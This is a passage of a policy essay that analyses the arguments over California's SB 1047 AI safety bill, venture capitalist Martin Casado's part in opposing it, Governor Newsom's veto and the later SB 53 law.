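Wiener amended two of the provisions that were in dispute over open models. The first was the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch". A company cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so a duty to do so would have ruled out open release. Wiener wrote in July that he had never intended such a duty and had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that the wording about the developer's control covered only modified versions of a model, not the model itself. The definition was awkward, and this was a fair reading of it. The final text settled the matter by limiting the requirement to models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer.

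The second was responsibility for modified models. In the *Lawfare* podcast *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), Wiener said that a heavily fine-tuned model effectively becomes someone else's. Under the final text, this happened only if the fine-tuning exceeded both of the bill's limits. Casado told Sriram's listeners that for open source the bill applied only to fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. That describes when the person doing the fine-tuning became responsible, but omits that the original developer remained responsible for cheaper changes.

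Inexpensive modifications make open release difficult, because anyone with the parameters can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Under the final bill, the developer had to test for such changes and take reasonable care to prevent modified versions from causing critical harm. It could not release a model if the risk was unreasonable. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that, even after nine rounds of amendments, the duty to protect models against misuse and modification was incompatible with sharing them openly. The article overstated the requirements by calling them "binding guarantees", because the bill required only reasonable protections. But unlike the shutdown clause, the clause on misuse and modification did not clearly exempt models that were no longer under the developer's control.

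This is the strongest part of Casado's case. A company could safely publish a large model only if it was confident that no cheap modification would make the model catastrophic, and cautious lawyers might refuse to approve the release even when the risk was small. Supporters would answer that a model that fails this test should not be public, since nobody can recall it once it is released.

The concern extended beyond investors. In arguing against an earlier version of the bill, Mozilla and the open-model groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face said that the maker of a word processor cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. This resembles Casado's database comparison and has the same weakness, since a ransom note would not have counted as a critical harm under the bill.

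Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many startups use open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* answered a related worry about an earlier version of the bill by saying that once a company like Meta had tested a model, others could retrain it without further tests. The bill put little burden on a startup that built on an open model, but it could have reduced the number of very large open models available. It would not have covered smaller models, including every open-weight model that startups were using when Casado spoke.

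### The $130 million startup

Casado also thought that the bill would cover some startups directly. He asked Sriram to imagine one that had raised $130 million, spent 80 percent of it on chips and worked on a single model for five years. He called this "a pretty modest startup". Its spending on chips comes to $104 million, just above the cost condition. If it rented them at the price and speed used above, it would get:

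- $104 million ÷ $2 = 52 million chip-hours;
- 52 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

The startup would therefore fall short of the 10^26 threshold even if it spent all its money on one model. It would meet both conditions only if the chips' rental price fell below about $1.50 an hour. If it used as little as 4 percent of the chips' time to serve customers, its training cost would also drop below $100 million.

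Buying the chips could change the result, because the bill valued computation at cloud prices, not at what the company had paid. If the $104 million bought about 3,500 chips at $30,000 each, running all of them on one model for a little over two years would meet both conditions. Casado's example is therefore possible, but the company would have to devote nearly all its hardware to one model for a very long time.

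Wiener's claim that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" was also too simple. The bill had no exemption for young companies, and Andreessen Horowitz wrote that several startups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train models. But such companies could afford an auditor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" in its analysis of the June version, partly because they applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train.

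The firm warned more broadly that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. That does not fit the final text, which put no safety duties on anyone below the fine-tuning limits.

### Would Anthropic set the standard?

Casado also worried that courts would hold smaller companies to the safety standard of whichever company spent the most on safety. He expected that to be Anthropic, and thought the result would be "good for Anthropic, but bad for the rest of us". He compared it to the GDPR, which he thought had protected the large social networks from new competitors.

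The final text of SB 1047 gives Casado's case some support. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of other developers of "comparably powerful models". If Anthropic improved its protocol, a court could then find a rival's unchanged protocol inferior.

But this was one of four factors courts would have weighed, none of them conclusive, and they would have compared a developer with the makers of similar models as a group. They would also have looked at how well the developer followed its own protocol and how carefully it investigated the risks. Because every covered developer would have had to publish its protocol, a smaller company could have copied much of Anthropic's work without paying for the research behind it.

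Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill would give them control of the market. But their opposition does not address Casado's specific point about Anthropic, which had asked for several of the August amendments.

### The letters and the charge of deception

Wiener and a16z argued most heatedly over whether developers could go to prison. As it stood in July, the bill required developers to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie, not an honest mistake about a model.

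Ramaswamy conceded in his reply that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but objected that company officers would have to swear to predictions about uncertain harms. Lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable danger, he argued, and the lists would be useless to the state. This criticism of the clause was sensible and did not depend on the claim that honest mistakes could send people to prison.

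He also complained that the bill was vague. The July text required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but its only explanation of the phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and replaced "reasonable assurance" with a standard that courts have long applied. They did not resolve his objection about the bill's reach beyond California. Wiener said that the law would apply only to developers doing business in the state, but even the final definition of a developer did not mention any connection to California.

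Lovely accused a16z of "misleading claims and outright lies", including its statement that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for the hazards the bill defined. That statement was false, and the definition of reasonable assurance that Ramaswamy later quoted contradicts it. Lovely's accusation about the kill switch is less convincing because the July text was ambiguous. Lovely also criticised the firm for warning of criminal liability without explaining that it applied only to people who lied to the government.

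Casado mentioned neither prison nor the kill switch in his interview with Sriram. Andreessen Horowitz's warning about jail appeared on the firm's page for its interview with Anjney Midha. That warning referred to developers "misrepresenting a model's capabilities," which made it more accurate than Y Combinator's version. Wiener blamed "some within a16z" for the prison story but named nobody. Lovely attributed only one false statement to Casado by name, the earlier "black box" claim, which Casado had retracted. Casado did make the claims about Meta, the $130 million startup and Anthropic, and of these, the one about Meta's existing models was plainly wrong.

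## His influence on the opposition and on Newsom's veto

Casado played a large part in the public argument over SB 1047 and helped organise its opponents, though few details of the organising are public. No published account shows him dealing with Governor Newsom or his staff. One passage of the veto message closely resembles Casado's argument about small models, but other people with much better access to Newsom were pressing him to reject the bill.

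### His part in the public argument

Sriram Krishnan, a friend and colleague of Casado's, introduced him to listeners as one of the people leading the opposition to the bill. Less friendly observers also thought Casado prominent. Brice called him "a particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists who opposed SB 1047. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, singled him out after the veto as an ungracious winner.

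Casado agreed that he had led the debate, but had misgivings about having done so. At a *Fortune* conference in December 2024, he said that a venture capitalist has an obvious bias, so he "should be a voice" without driving the conversation, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation." He hoped that academics and technologists would advise policymakers from then on.

Casado had been posting since late April, which put him in the debate early and where much of it took place. On the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who criticised the bill, said that the debate picked up around May, that much of it took place on Twitter and Substack, and that the conventional media joined much later.

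Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) described an explosion of criticism from tech workers on social media that failed to stop the bill's "steady advance" through the legislature. By the end, the bill's opponents were relying on the governor for a veto.

### Organising the opposition

The best evidence that Casado did more than argue comes from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who had attacked the bill at a Y Combinator event. In his newsletter after the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024), he thanked Casado first, for having "organized significant community efforts". He also credited Garry Tan with organising Y Combinator against the bill, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her institute with having "connected with politicians".

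Ng knew the campaign from the inside, but people tend to be generous when they thank allies, and he did not describe what Casado had organised. The *Open Letter* that asked Newsom for a veto gives some idea of Casado's circle, although Casado did not sign it. The first signatory is Ion Stoica, Casado's co-author in *The Economist*. Three others worked for a16z, and seven worked for Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company that a16z had recently funded.

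These connections do not show that he recruited anyone. Meta, Google and Mozilla had their own reasons to oppose the bill, and Y Combinator ran its own campaign.

### Did opponents outnumber supporters?

Casado told Sriram that there were "very few voices in favor" of SB 1047, and he seems to have put the ratio at about ten opponents to each supporter. He discounted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as Canadian academics with no experience in tech policy who would not have to live with the result. He did count Yann LeCun, who was also outside California, because LeCun's employer was based there.

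The open letters do not show opponents outnumbering supporters by anything like ten to one. The opponents' letter lists 228 signatories, but at least four people appear twice and six worked for one company, Kindo. On the other side, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". More than 125 people in the entertainment industry also asked Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

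Signatures mostly measure how hard each side worked to collect them, but support from AI company employees deserves extra weight. Lovely reported that more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic backed the bill. Employees of leading AI companies told Newsom that its requirements were "feasible and appropriate", according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. These employees knew the work that the bill would have required, and some backed it even though their employers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it.

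Polls also favoured the bill. Fortune (2024) cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported it. Such results depend heavily on how the pollster describes the bill, because most people have never heard of it. Alexander accused opponents of publishing a poll with a loaded question, and reported that the two sides then agreed on a fair wording. With that wording, Californians supported the bill by 62 to 25, and tech workers also strongly supported it.

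Casado may have been right that most investors and startup founders, the people he dealt with every day, opposed the bill. *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* describes meeting many founders at a "Veto Party" who were sincerely worried about open source. But Casado had also claimed majority opposition across academics, researchers, students and politicians, and the legislature had passed the bill easily.

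### The veto message and his arguments

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with some of Casado's case, rejected some of it and passed over much of the rest.

| Casado's argument | Newsom's message |
|---|---|
| A model's size is no guide to its danger | Small, specialised models may prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so |
| Lawmakers should regulate uses | The bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings |
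| Nobody has shown that AI adds a new risk | Rules need evidence, but the threat is real |
| AI progress is slowing | Capabilities are growing "at an impressive pace" |
| Developer liability breaks with past policy | No mention |
| Companies would stop releasing open models | No mention |
| Startups would suffer | No mention, apart from a general concern for innovation |

The first row is the closest match. Alexander doubted that "a single person in the world" held the view in Newsom's message, since opponents had always wanted small models left alone. Casado did believe that small models could be more dangerous than large ones, but he never asked the state to regulate them. He argued that the bill therefore had the wrong target, while Newsom argued that it covered too little and would give the public a "false sense of security".

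Newsom's demand for evidence also resembles Casado's, but Newsom had heard it from people who wrote to him directly. In a letter of 15 August, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), eight Democratic members of Congress from California told him that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected "demonstrable" harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. In his veto message, Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". These are common phrases, so the overlap may be accidental. Newsom had also received the argument for regulating uses of AI. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

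Newsom disagreed with Casado on whether the state should act at all. Casado saw no need for any government to write special rules for model developers. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He also disagreed with OpenAI and several of the members of Congress, who wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

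Supporters doubted that these were Newsom's real reasons. Zvi pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill would mainly have made companies adopt safety protocols, which Newsom said he wanted. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. If Newsom chose his reasons after deciding to veto the bill, even a close match between them and Casado's arguments would be weak evidence that Casado influenced him.

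### Who had access to the governor

Politico's account of the veto names three venture capitalists who fought the bill, Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway, but not Casado. Conway had supported both Newsom and Wiener. According to Alexander, Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and rallied the tech industry behind him. Casado's firm could also reach Newsom through its lobbyist Jason Kinney, whom Transformer described as a Newsom confidant.

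Newsom also heard from senior members of his own party. Nancy Pelosi, who is close to him, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune reported. She may have had a family reason to oppose it, because Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and her daughter was a possible rival. Zoe Lofgren, who led the congressional letter, sat with Newsom at the Democratic convention a few days after sending it. CSET's *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047* reported that observers thought these members of Congress and lobbying by tech and venture capital firms were key factors in his veto.

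Newsom may have needed little persuading to veto the bill. Politico called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year. He had resisted other limits on technology, including restrictions on self-driving trucks, and California's budget depends heavily on taxes from its wealthiest residents. The labour leader Lorena Gonzalez told the Los Angeles Times in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), "His favorite word is 'innovation.'"

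Newsom suggested he was undecided. Earlier that September, he told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, people who could call him had the advantage, and there is no report that Casado was one of them. Casado's campaign could still have contributed to the veto by making the bill controversial. Newsom said SB 1047 had "created its own weather system", and a governor can more easily veto a bill that divides his party than one nobody has publicly attacked.

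The bill's supporters mostly blamed money and connections for their defeat. Alexander, drawing on anonymous sources in their camp, wrote that the winning side had been building political influence for decades, longer than the AI safety movement had existed. He judged a16z "only one of several major players", and perhaps not the most politically powerful, though it had attracted most of the attention on Twitter. Transformer argued that Newsom needed to avoid alienating powerful donors if he wanted to run for president.

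The bill's backers would find it more comfortable to have lost to money than to have lost the argument, so this account needs some outside support. Some comes from Politico, which reported that Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, particularly from an industry so important to state revenue. Ball thought the bill's backers had also hurt themselves by refusing to change its core provisions until very late.

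### Fei-Fei Li and the members of Congress

Casado's arguments could have reached Newsom through other people. The documentary maker traced talking points from a16z's lobbying to Li, then to members of Congress and finally to Pelosi.

Li published her objections on 6 August in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill...* (2024), an op-ed in *Fortune*. She argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, deprive academics of open models and set an "arbitrary threshold". Casado also made all three arguments. Li wrote of "little tech", a term a16z uses for startups. She also said that a "kill switch" would devastate open source, a claim the bill's supporters called false.

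Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's new AI company, then worth about $1 billion, and Lovely criticised her for not disclosing this in the op-ed. Casado also didn't disclose the investment when he told Krishnan's listeners that Li was one of the bill's most notable opponents. Krishnan praised the op-ed without mentioning the investment. Pelosi then cited Li, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the other members of Congress in its letter against the bill.

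The investment gave listeners a reason for caution, but it does not show that Li was repeating what her investors told her. She ran an academic institute, so her concern for researchers who depend on open models fits her work. Congress did not simply follow her either. Lofgren had probably formed her opinion before Li's op-ed appeared, because she first wrote to Wiener the next day, 7 August, and said in that letter that she had "carefully reviewed" the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

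Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) explained their reasoning in a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, after the major amendments. They drew on their committee's staff, academic research and a statement from Mozilla. They proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make biological and other weapons, which was not one of Casado's main arguments. They mentioned that their staff regularly consulted venture capitalists, among many other groups. A San Francisco Chronicle article, republished by Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, said the earlier congressional letter seemed to echo Meta and Andreessen. Casado may have helped make these arguments familiar, but there is no evidence that he persuaded Li or Lofgren of them.

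### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with Li and other experts on new safeguards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li went on to co-lead the state's working group on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote a second bill, SB 53, which his office presented as turning leading AI companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

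SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. It has no minimum training cost, but its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but SB 53 gives the state no new power to sue for damages when someone uses a model to cause a disaster. It does not require a shutdown switch or yearly outside audits.

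Newsom had objected to regulating models by size, but within a year he signed a law that did so. This suggests that the objection, the argument on which he and Casado had agreed most closely, was never decisive. He may also have minded a crude threshold less once the duties attached to it were lighter.

Casado got more of what he wanted on subjects the veto message left out. SB 53 drops the liability provisions he considered the worst part of SB 1047. It does not hold developers responsible for other people's modified versions of their models, which removes the most serious obstacle to open release. His $130 million startup would avoid the heaviest duties unless its revenue passed $500 million. These changes also suited many others, including the large AI companies, so they are not proof of his influence.

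### How he has described the fight since

In August 2025, Casado discussed AI politics with Anjney Midha on their firm's podcast. According to the notes to Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), *The State of American AI Policy*, the United States had shifted dramatically from wanting to "pause AI" to wanting to win a race, partly because of China's rapid progress. The notes also say that the earlier push for regulation caught technologists off guard, and that people wrongly compared open-source AI to nuclear weapons. They praise the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for promoting science and open source.

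He returned to the subject in January 2026, in an a16z podcast episode on whether to regulate the use or the development of AI. According to the firm's summary, he and his colleagues argued that rules on development are hard to define and easy to evade. They also warned that regulatory uncertainty was pushing American developers and researchers towards Chinese open models. In 2024, his main example of this danger was Meta withholding models from Europe.

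SB 53, which had just taken effect, regulates development, so the argument counts against it as well as against SB 1047. Casado had wanted to leave the conversation to academics, but he soon rejoined it.
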